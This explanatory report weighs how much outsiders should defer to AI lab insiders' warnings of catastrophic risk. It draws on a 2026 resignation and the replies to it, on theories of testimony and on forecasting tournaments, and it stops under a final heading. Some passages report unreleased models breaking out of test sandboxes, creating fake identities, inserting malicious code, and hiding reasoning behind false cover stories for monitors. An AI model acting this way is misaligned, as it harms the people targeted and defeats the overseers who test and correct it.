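# How much outsiders should defer to AI lab insiders on catastrophic risk

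## What does it mean to defer to AI lab insiders about catastrophe?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI systems. Some of their employees say publicly that the technology could kill everyone, while the companies say they are managing the danger well. Most outsiders can check neither claim because they cannot examine unreleased models. The speakers also have jobs, shares and reputations that depend on what the world believes about AI. How much their statements should change an outsider's beliefs is a question about testimony, an old subject in philosophy. Since autumn 2026, it has also been a practical question for legislators and investors.

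In this report, an insider is a current or recent employee or executive of an AI lab. An outsider is anyone without access to the labs' unreleased models and internal results, which includes most professors and officials. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or loss of human control on a global scale. People in the field call their personal estimate of this chance "p(doom)", but they use the term loosely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction while others include a wider range of disasters. Deferring to someone means moving one's belief towards theirs because they hold it, rather than because of the reasons they give.

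### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the post had passed 150 million views two days later.

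Similar resignations had happened before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four notable exits or mass statements from the leading labs since 2023, and Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. This time, though, current staff agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction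 or something similarly bad, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes two readings of all this that spread quickly. Many people outside the labs heard a safety alarm, while others saw fear marketing, timed a few weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Richard Seymour put the second reading most bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. The communication scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning outright. Anthropic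 said in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks.

The quarrel over motive settles less than it seems to. A sincere man can be wrong about the end of the world, and a salesman can be right about it. (Coxon, as it happens, left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.)

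### Believing them, agreeing with them, acting on it

In the post, Coxon asks readers to accept that people inside the labs have this fear, that it is justified, and that somebody should do something about it. A reader can accept any of these claims without the others, as several commentators did.

The easiest part to grant is that insiders hold the fear. Hubinger and Marks are first-hand witnesses to what their colleagues say. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* draws on several months of conversations with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that they were increasingly frightened. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who does not share the fear, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that Coxon is sincere and that a substantial group at the labs agrees with him, though Lambert is unsure it is a majority. Coxon's own thread gives some reason for the same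 doubt. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the people building AI believe it could kill us all.

It also matters which forecast a reader defers to, because the insiders' forecasts differ. Coxon said catastrophe "could" happen by the end of the decade, but gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for the period up to 2036. He also stressed that the risk from current models is low; he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. Marks spoke of the next few years, and included outcomes about as bad as extinction.

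It is much harder to say whether the fear is justified. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, and a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement. Many serious researchers put the probability far lower, some at effectively zero. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he worries about biological risks and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, accepts that the engineers believe what they say but denies that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

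Newport nonetheless wants the companies to stop work on agents that run unsupervised for days with access to hacking tools, since those can do great harm without superintelligence. Darren Jones, a former UK Treasury minister, went further in separating the case for action from belief in the warnings. He wrote that opinion ranged from fear that humanity would end to suspicion of marketing hype, and that governments must step in "either way".

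Accepting an insider's warning does not settle what to do about it. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to pass, so even a reader who believes every word does not know what to do next. What to do depends on costs, values, and who has the right to impose a risk on whom. Coxon's three years of pretraining research give him no special authority on those questions, and he did not claim any. Part of his complaint was that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

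### Which insider is speaking

"AI insiders say" covers people in very different positions. An executive speaks for the firm and answers to its investors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a less specific outcome than Hubinger's "kill all humans". A capabilities researcher, as Coxon was, works on making models more capable and knows firsthand how fast they are improving, but may or may not have studied how they could get out of control.

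Safety researchers such as Hubinger and Marks study catastrophic risk, but many of them took the job because they were already worried about it. Marks writes that he works at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction-level outcomes less likely, so only part of his concern comes from what he learned there.

Former employees can talk more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak openly about the risk, and by now he is closer to a distinguished outsider. He has put the risk at 10% to 20%. Axios gives this as his figure for human extinction and Lichtenberg as his figure for AI-driven catastrophe, which shows how easily a number can be separated from its definition.

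Some people fit several of these categories. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. That week he wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. Anyone who wants to discount or credit his view because of his position must first decide whether to treat him as a former employee, a former official or a current director.

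If Marks is right about seniority, the people with the widest view of the evidence are the most afraid, which would be some reason to take their fear seriously. But this is one employee's impression, and senior employees differ from junior ones in other ways too. Lambert observes that many of the deepest insiders were also the earliest to bet on rapid progress, and he suspects that this leads them to overrate what AI self-improvement will deliver.

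### Deference by degrees

Nobody has to choose between swallowing Hubinger's estimate whole and throwing it away. Take an outsider who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 1%, and who then reads Hubinger's post and treats his figure as exactly 10%. One simple rule is a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − *w*) × own figure + *w* × insider's figure

Here *w* is the degree of deference, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If the outsider's estimate is 1% and the insider's is 10%, a weighted average moves the outsider to 3.25% when *w* is 0.25 and to 5.5% when *w* is 0.5. If the outsider instead averages the odds on a logarithmic scale, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9 average to about 1 to 30, so a *w* of 0.5 gives roughly 3.2%. "Meeting the insider halfway" is therefore ambiguous, particularly for small probabilities.

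How much weight to give an insider's view can also depend on the claim. It would be reasonable to defer almost completely to Marks on what his colleagues fear, partly on whether they are right, and hardly at all on what Congress should do.

Being persuaded by evidence is different from deferring. Marks pointed out that models from more than one developer had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into the systems of real companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed such incidents. A reader who looks up the disclosures and becomes more worried is responding to evidence, and would have done the same if a stranger had mentioned them. Deference begins when a reader accepts claims they can't check, and in September there was little they could check. Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg's observation that Coxon revealed no non-public information about either company's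 practices. Beyond the public evidence, readers had largely just the fact that someone in Coxon's position believed what he did.

### Replacing one's own judgment, or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about how an expert's word should affect the reasons a listener already has. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange describes the two main positions while developing a theory about trusting AI systems. Both positions began as accounts of trusting people.

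Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that once I recognise someone as an authority on a subject, their judgment replaces my own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. The best argument for this view is based on track records. Suppose a doctor answers nine in ten yes-or-no diagnostic questions correctly and a patient answers six in ten, with their mistakes unrelated. Over a hundred questions they will disagree about 42 times, and the doctor will be right in about 36 of those disagreements. The patient therefore does best by always adopting the doctor's answer, and will lose accuracy on average by occasionally following a hunch instead.

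Jennifer Lackey and others hold the total evidence view, on which the expert's word is one weighty reason among the listener's other reasons. Supporters of this view can point to the remaining six disagreements. If the patient can tell which six they are, perhaps because she took a medicine the doctor never asked about, she gives up correct answers by discarding her own reasons.

Lackey's deeper worry is that people sometimes grow up in, or join, communities whose authorities are badly wrong, and those who have let an authority's judgment replace their own have no way to notice. This worry may apply to the AI labs, where Lambert says people work with "a religious energy" that distorts their understanding of technical progress. The danger he describes is greatest for junior staff, but an outsider who defers entirely to those staff inherits it.

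For extinction forecasts the total evidence view seems to me the only workable one of the two.

The track-record argument for preemption doesn't apply to predictions of human extinction, because nobody has a track record of making them. Preemption still makes sense on narrower questions, such as what an unreleased model did in a test last week, because an insider who saw the result will be more reliable than an outsider who is guessing.

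Lange lists four grounds for not deferring to an AI system, and they apply reasonably well to people too. The question may lie outside the field where the authority has proved reliable, the authority may show signs of systematic bias, an equally reliable authority may disagree, or the listener may have a reason that the authority plausibly never considered. The first ground applies to Hubinger's 10% figure, and Lambert and Newport may count as equally reliable authorities who disagree.

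Defenders of preemption have one good reply, which is that many outsiders have no prior reasons of their own to rely on when they think about superintelligence. Lange grants that preemption is most attractive in that situation. The 1% in the example above might rest on careful thought, or it might be only a feeling that the world generally carries on. If it is only a feeling, weighing it against an expert's view gives it too much credit.

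### Choosing between experts

Both accounts assume that the listener has already found the authority. In September 2026 Hubinger and Lambert disagreed, and the listener could not judge the technical dispute between them. Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* considers a novice in this position, who must choose between two rival experts without the knowledge to assess their claims directly. Goldman found five kinds of evidence that the novice might still use.

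A novice can listen to the experts' arguments and, though unable to verify much of what they say, may notice who answers objections and who avoids them. Coxon's posts contained little argument to assess. Marks at least outlined an argument that developers cannot program an AI's behaviour as they would ordinary software, that their methods only nudge it, and that the plan, so far as there is one, is for AI systems to align their successors. Lambert answers that human bottlenecks in building models will slow self-improvement, and that systems superhuman at mathematics and software remain weak in intuition and creativity. A novice can follow both arguments and still not know how much those bottlenecks will slow self-improvement.

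Outsiders can also check whether other experts agree. Coxon had the support of Hubinger, Marks and Christiano, and the Anthropic safety researcher Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Goldman warned that numbers alone prove little, since followers who would repeat whatever a guru said add no evidence to his claim. Popularity is even weaker evidence. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views don't show whether Coxon was right.

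Outsiders can also consider how people able to judge the experts appraise them, including through formal credentials such as degrees, prizes and posts. Hinton's Nobel Prize and Hubinger's job are real credentials in machine learning, but no institution certifies skill in forecasting human extinction.

Goldman's fourth kind of evidence is the experts' interests and biases. The share offering made this the most popular test in September, but most people applied it only to the labs, even though sceptics have stakes too. Lambert, for example, says he feels exposed as a supporter of open models, which anyone can download, because he expects severe restrictions on them if someone uses one for a serious attack.

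Track records are often the most useful evidence, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Goldman's example is a predicted eclipse, which anyone can check by looking up on the day. The labs have a strong record on AI's capabilities, and Lambert concedes that people there have been right "again and again", and better than he was. But Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. Neither example shows how well insiders predict catastrophe. If an insider puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, humanity's survival would be little evidence against that estimate, since it made survival likely, and if humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check the estimate.

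### Whom the public trusts now

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

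The survey came from one of the companies it covered, though the results don't flatter that company. Its fieldwork was also done at least nine months before Coxon resigned. The bigger limit is that the question was about trust to make decisions. Someone could believe what Hubinger wrote about the danger and, for that reason, not want his employer in charge of it. The figures are therefore only suggestive about whose factual claims people accept. They do point to a difficulty, because the experts Americans trust most are independent of the labs, and most of them have never seen the unreleased models that make insiders' testimony valuable.

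## What do insiders know that outsiders do not?

The value of insiders' access depends on what it lets them see. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe usually has four steps: AI systems become capable enough to do enormous damage, some of them act on aims nobody intended, the safeguards around them fail, and the harm spreads worldwide before anyone can stop it. An unpublished test result might give insiders reason to think one of these steps is far more likely, without changing their estimates for the other three.

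Suppose an outsider gives the four steps probabilities of 40%, 30%, 30% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they give about 1%. If insiders then convince her that the capability step is certain, her total rises to 2.7%. To reach Hubinger's 10%, she would also have to raise the other three to about 46% each. Learning about one step can change her estimates of the others, since a more capable model is harder to guard. Even so, an insider who knows everything about capability may not be able to resolve most of her uncertainty.

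### How far ahead the internal models are

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in the company's labs were not far ahead of what the public could use for free, but this kind of claim is no longer true. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking, and offered it only to a few dozen organisations. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham guessed that other companies would need six to eighteen months to match it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of another model, "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release.

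The most alarming account came in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

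Ten days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some measurements of the company's models, including three it has not released, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 凤凰网, a large Chinese news site, reported the values from his charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). One chart uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, scores 179.4. The internal models from August, September and November score 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3.

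By September, Anthropic had an internal model better than Fable 5.2, and its newest internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. The internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so at that pace the lead is about two months.

The lead is slightly longer when measured by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text once pretraining ends, so lower is better. The November model's loss is 0.225 and Fable 5.2's is 0.237, a difference almost as large as the total improvement in Anthropic's released models since April. The August internal model was already at 0.238, close to Fable 5.2's loss, so the lead is about three months. At OpenAI, which measures loss on its own code, the latest internal model is at 0.732 and the public GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that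 OpenAI's figure has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, which would make its lead a little over two months.

So the lead at these two companies is about two or three months. That roughly fits Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which reported in September that lab staff work with new models weeks before the public does and see early training data months ahead. Google has not published a comparable curve. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a seven-point lead counts as "far more powerful", because nobody has published what a point on the index means for abilities such as hacking or deception.

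Insiders learn what models can do before outsiders, but this head start doesn't last long because the models' output reveals some of it. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. A competent reader can check a proof without access to the model that found it.

### What the training records revealed

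Staff can also watch a model improve during training, and Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong the trained model will be. Outsiders had almost none of this data until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He admitted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

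Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used the figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 and found that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. AI forecasters would want to know that, and people at OpenAI had the measurements months before everyone else. A few outsiders doubt the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI concedes that it used little test data.

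Even if the curve is accurate, it is easy to read too much into it. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than OpenAI's o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's index, at 137 to o3's 149. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error, and much of o3's ability came from that stage. Outsiders still lack much of the relevant data. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) has to guess how the companies measure improvements in their own algorithms, and asks them to publish the results so that others can assess whether AI research could become self-accelerating.

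Kaplan's essay also corrected a mistake about computing power. For years outsiders have estimated how many operations it takes to train each leading model, partly because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their strictest duties above 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, the estimates for Anthropic were usually too high, and most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, even counting reinforcement learning. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

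Outsiders knew how good Claude was because they could test the released models, but they misjudged why it was good. They credited computing power with gains that came from better algorithms, so they expected dangerous progress to come with huge training runs that regulators could count. backslashN worried that the news undermines plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips.

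Outsiders should defer almost completely on a question like this, because Anthropic has the number in its records and could hardly be mistaken about it. The company has been asking since June for a lower legal threshold of 10^25, which gave it a reason to publish, but that casts more doubt on the timing of the publication than on the number.

### Tests, incidents and plans

Companies publish summaries of how they test their models and keep the full records to themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the material behind one of Anthropic's public risk reports, including five passages missing from the public version, an internal review of the report, and some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's own research.

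Information withheld from the public can change the impression a report leaves. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was true, but it would have left a reader less worried than Anthropic was.

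When METR studied the same question in the autumn, Anthropic withheld even more from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That evidence is mainly about AI capabilities and how soon systems might be able to improve themselves.

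Even an insider who knows every test score may not know how capable a model is. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

We can learn more about misaligned behaviour and failing safeguards from incidents like the break-outs that Marks mentioned. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and researchers later discovered that the agents involved had built their own message board. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Meta has also reported models getting out of isolated test environments. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to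 slip malicious code into an open-source project.

Mainly, outsiders don't know how many test runs the reported incidents came from. Nineteen unsanctioned actions would be alarming in a hundred runs and much less so in a million. Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents stayed inside a company, where no victim would complain. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers inside were worried because the problem had turned out to be more widespread and longer-standing than they first thought. His account is second-hand, but insiders would be the first to learn something like this. The same goes for Mills' report that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write out a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A few published transcripts would help outsiders judge how common and serious this is.

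The most important thing insiders know about safety plans may be that there isn't one. The companies publish rules for when they will test, delay or restrict a model. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and in late November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Neither measure is a method for controlling a system smarter than its makers. Hubinger has said that Anthropic lacks such a method, and outsiders have good reason to believe him, since in his job he would probably know. That doesn't mean nobody will find one, and Mills' sources disagree about this. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

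Insiders also feel the pressures on those plans, very little of which appears in public documents. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Coxon, more careful than his resignation post might suggest, said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected that it would eventually have to cut corners if the race continued, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. His expectation about cutting corners is a prediction rather than testimony about what he saw, so his access helps with it only to the extent that the next few years resemble the past few months.

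### When the same evidence gives different answers

Access to a lab's models gives insiders authority only if they have seen the relevant evidence, though people often argue as if access were enough. Few employees of a large company can claim to have seen all the relevant evidence. It must also point clearly enough in one direction that those who see it tend to agree, and often it does not.

Anthropic's acceleration is a good example. In informal polls on the company's Slack, reported by Brinsa, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These numbers measure different things, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. But an outsider who heard only the staff's figure could easily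 have mistaken it for the speed-up in the company's progress. The staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR estimated that roughly 80% of it did, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra, who read METR's public report without seeing the redacted parts, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed it. She had less evidence than Anthropic, but they disagreed partly about how to apply a definition, and insiders have no special advantage in doing that.

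Brinsa reports that the METR researchers weren't unanimous about the doubling either, although they had worked from the same records, and that a pace of 1.3 or three times the old one would not have surprised them. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate from benchmark scores alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

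Estimates from people with access range from Anthropic having barely sped up to it moving almost three times as fast as before, so deferring to them doesn't give outsiders a single figure. Outsiders do better to ask for the data behind the estimates than to choose whose estimate to trust.

### Ellsberg's warning

An older worry is that holding secrets makes people worse at learning from everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, raised it with Henry Kissinger in 1968, when Kissinger was about to join the White House. Ellsberg told him that people who gain access to highly classified information soon forget they ever lacked it and come to think of those who still lack it as fools. He said it takes them two or three years to learn that the secret material is often inaccurate and leaves a great deal out.

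By then the official has stopped listening to people without a clearance. Whenever one of them offered advice, he had to wonder what they would say if they knew what he knew, and this was so tiring that he gave up. Since he must also hide what he knows, he starts to think only about what he wants outsiders to believe when he talks to them. He may end up, Ellsberg said, "something like a moron", unable to learn even from people with far more experience than his own. Ellsberg later urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam up to 1968. Kissinger replied that policy was made very differently now, and asked whether there was really anything to learn from them.

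The comparison with AI labs is imperfect, because their employees argue with outsiders in public every day and much of what they know comes out within months. But Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who thinks safety judgment in the labs is badly distorted, says Ellsberg's description matches his own experience. He also says most lab employees have not yet worked there for two or three years.

If Ellsberg was right, outsiders should separate what insiders report from what they dismiss. An insider who says that the new model cheats on its tests is reporting something he has seen. If he adds that the critics would change their minds if they saw it too, he is guessing how other people would reason, which Ellsberg thought secrecy makes people worse at. Biologists, economists and historians know things about how disasters unfold that training logs don't contain, so a lab that has stopped listening to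 them will also miss evidence.

### How far the view extends

Access helps most with claims about a particular model over the next few months. The company can use its records to answer, at least partly, whether the November model follows instructions, what it did in a test last week and how quickly the next one is improving. On claims like these, people who see the evidence can come close to agreement. METR had private data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but differed over whether they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

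Looking even slightly further ahead is harder. Kaplan published the results of automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four recent Claude models. Lower scores are better, and 凤凰网 reports that they improve steadily as the models get bigger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. One explanation is that larger models are easier to align. Another is that Fable 5.2 behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Kaplan acknowledges that it showed the most awareness of being tested, and Coxon told Axios that models knowing when they are under test is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Insiders have more of these results than anyone, but they are left with the same two explanations as an outsider.

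There are no results for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellect in virtually every field. Mills reports that the internal models, though powerful, have not reached that level. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, they will be able to trick them, and many of today's safety methods will then "go out the window". If that is right, good behaviour in current models is weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Bad behaviour is somewhat better evidence of danger, because it shows that the training methods can fail, but it doesn't show how often they would fail in a much stronger system or whether people would fix them in time.

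Private evidence is least useful for judging the last step, in which harm spreads around the world. How far it spreads depends on hospitals, power grids, armies and governments, and on how quickly people notice and respond. A lab may have tested whether its model can help someone design a pathogen, but its private evidence doesn't show how the world would react to an outbreak.

The history of the warnings supports the same conclusion. Amodei and others had been telling Axios for years that AI might destroy humanity, long before any of the models in Kaplan's charts for 2026 existed. The new evidence may have made them more confident or moved their predicted dates earlier, but their belief cannot have come from it. An outsider who wants to assess that belief has to examine the arguments behind it, most of which are public.

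## Does building AI systems make someone good at judging catastrophic risk?

People who train AI models learn how to improve them and, with practice, how good the next one is likely to be. Forecasting a catastrophe also requires predicting how companies, governments, hospitals and armies will behave, and training models gives no practice in that. For example, in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who was then working for Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously read scans better than they could within five years, or possibly ten. Software did become good at reading scans, but hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025, partly because the job involves much more than reading scans.

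### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting how intuition goes wrong, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the same signs tend to come before the same outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, however clever they are. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, because bad intuitions can feel as certain as good ones.

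Training a model is fairly predictable. Loss falls smoothly enough that researchers can forecast it, and someone who guesses wrong often finds out within weeks. A good pretraining researcher's hunch about the next model therefore deserves a lot of weight.

AI catastrophe is not regular in this sense. It has never happened, so nobody has been able to learn which signs come before it. When a model cheats on its tests, the cheating may be an early sign of catastrophe or a bug that engineers will soon fix, and no insider has seen enough cases play out to know which.

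Feedback is just as scarce. Suppose one insider gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The first therefore gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so if humanity survives, that outcome favours the second insider's estimate by only 1.1 to 1. Humanity would have to survive about 24 such decades for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

Kahneman and Klein also observed that the same professional can be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and may not notice the boundary between them. A safety researcher gets real feedback on whether a model will cheat on a coding task, and could easily carry the confidence gained there into a forecast for 2036.

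Even at work, people can get worse feedback than they think. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had raised the value of their work, and the typical answer was that AI had doubled it. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier result. The tools have improved enormously since the trial, but it shows that people can use a technology every day and still misjudge how it affects their own speed.

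### What the forecasting tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, allows a rough test of whether knowing a subject helps people forecast it. The 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate, along with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known.

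Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, experts had given these results a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

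So knowing the field helped, though perhaps less than winning on all four questions suggests. All four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who was right about that was likely to do well on all of them.

Across the 38 questions, experts working in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than expertise did. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

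The groups disagreed far more about the long run. Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1% (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, though with only 38 questions it could have missed a modest one. The tournament therefore doesn't show that the better short-run forecasters were either more or less worried about the long run.

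Karger, the institute's research director, then looked for short-run questions that would help. He and his colleagues brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgment, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed. They estimated that the most informative question with an answer due by 2030 would close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

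Participants found a question that mattered to both sides, which was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a conclusion would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

The two sides agreed more on other questions than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of an outcome such as extinction or a halving of the population, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and insiders know more than most people about how fast AI is advancing. But the sceptics already expected very powerful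 AI this century and still put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, so knowing more about the pace of progress would not necessarily have changed their minds.

### How lab staff compare with other experts

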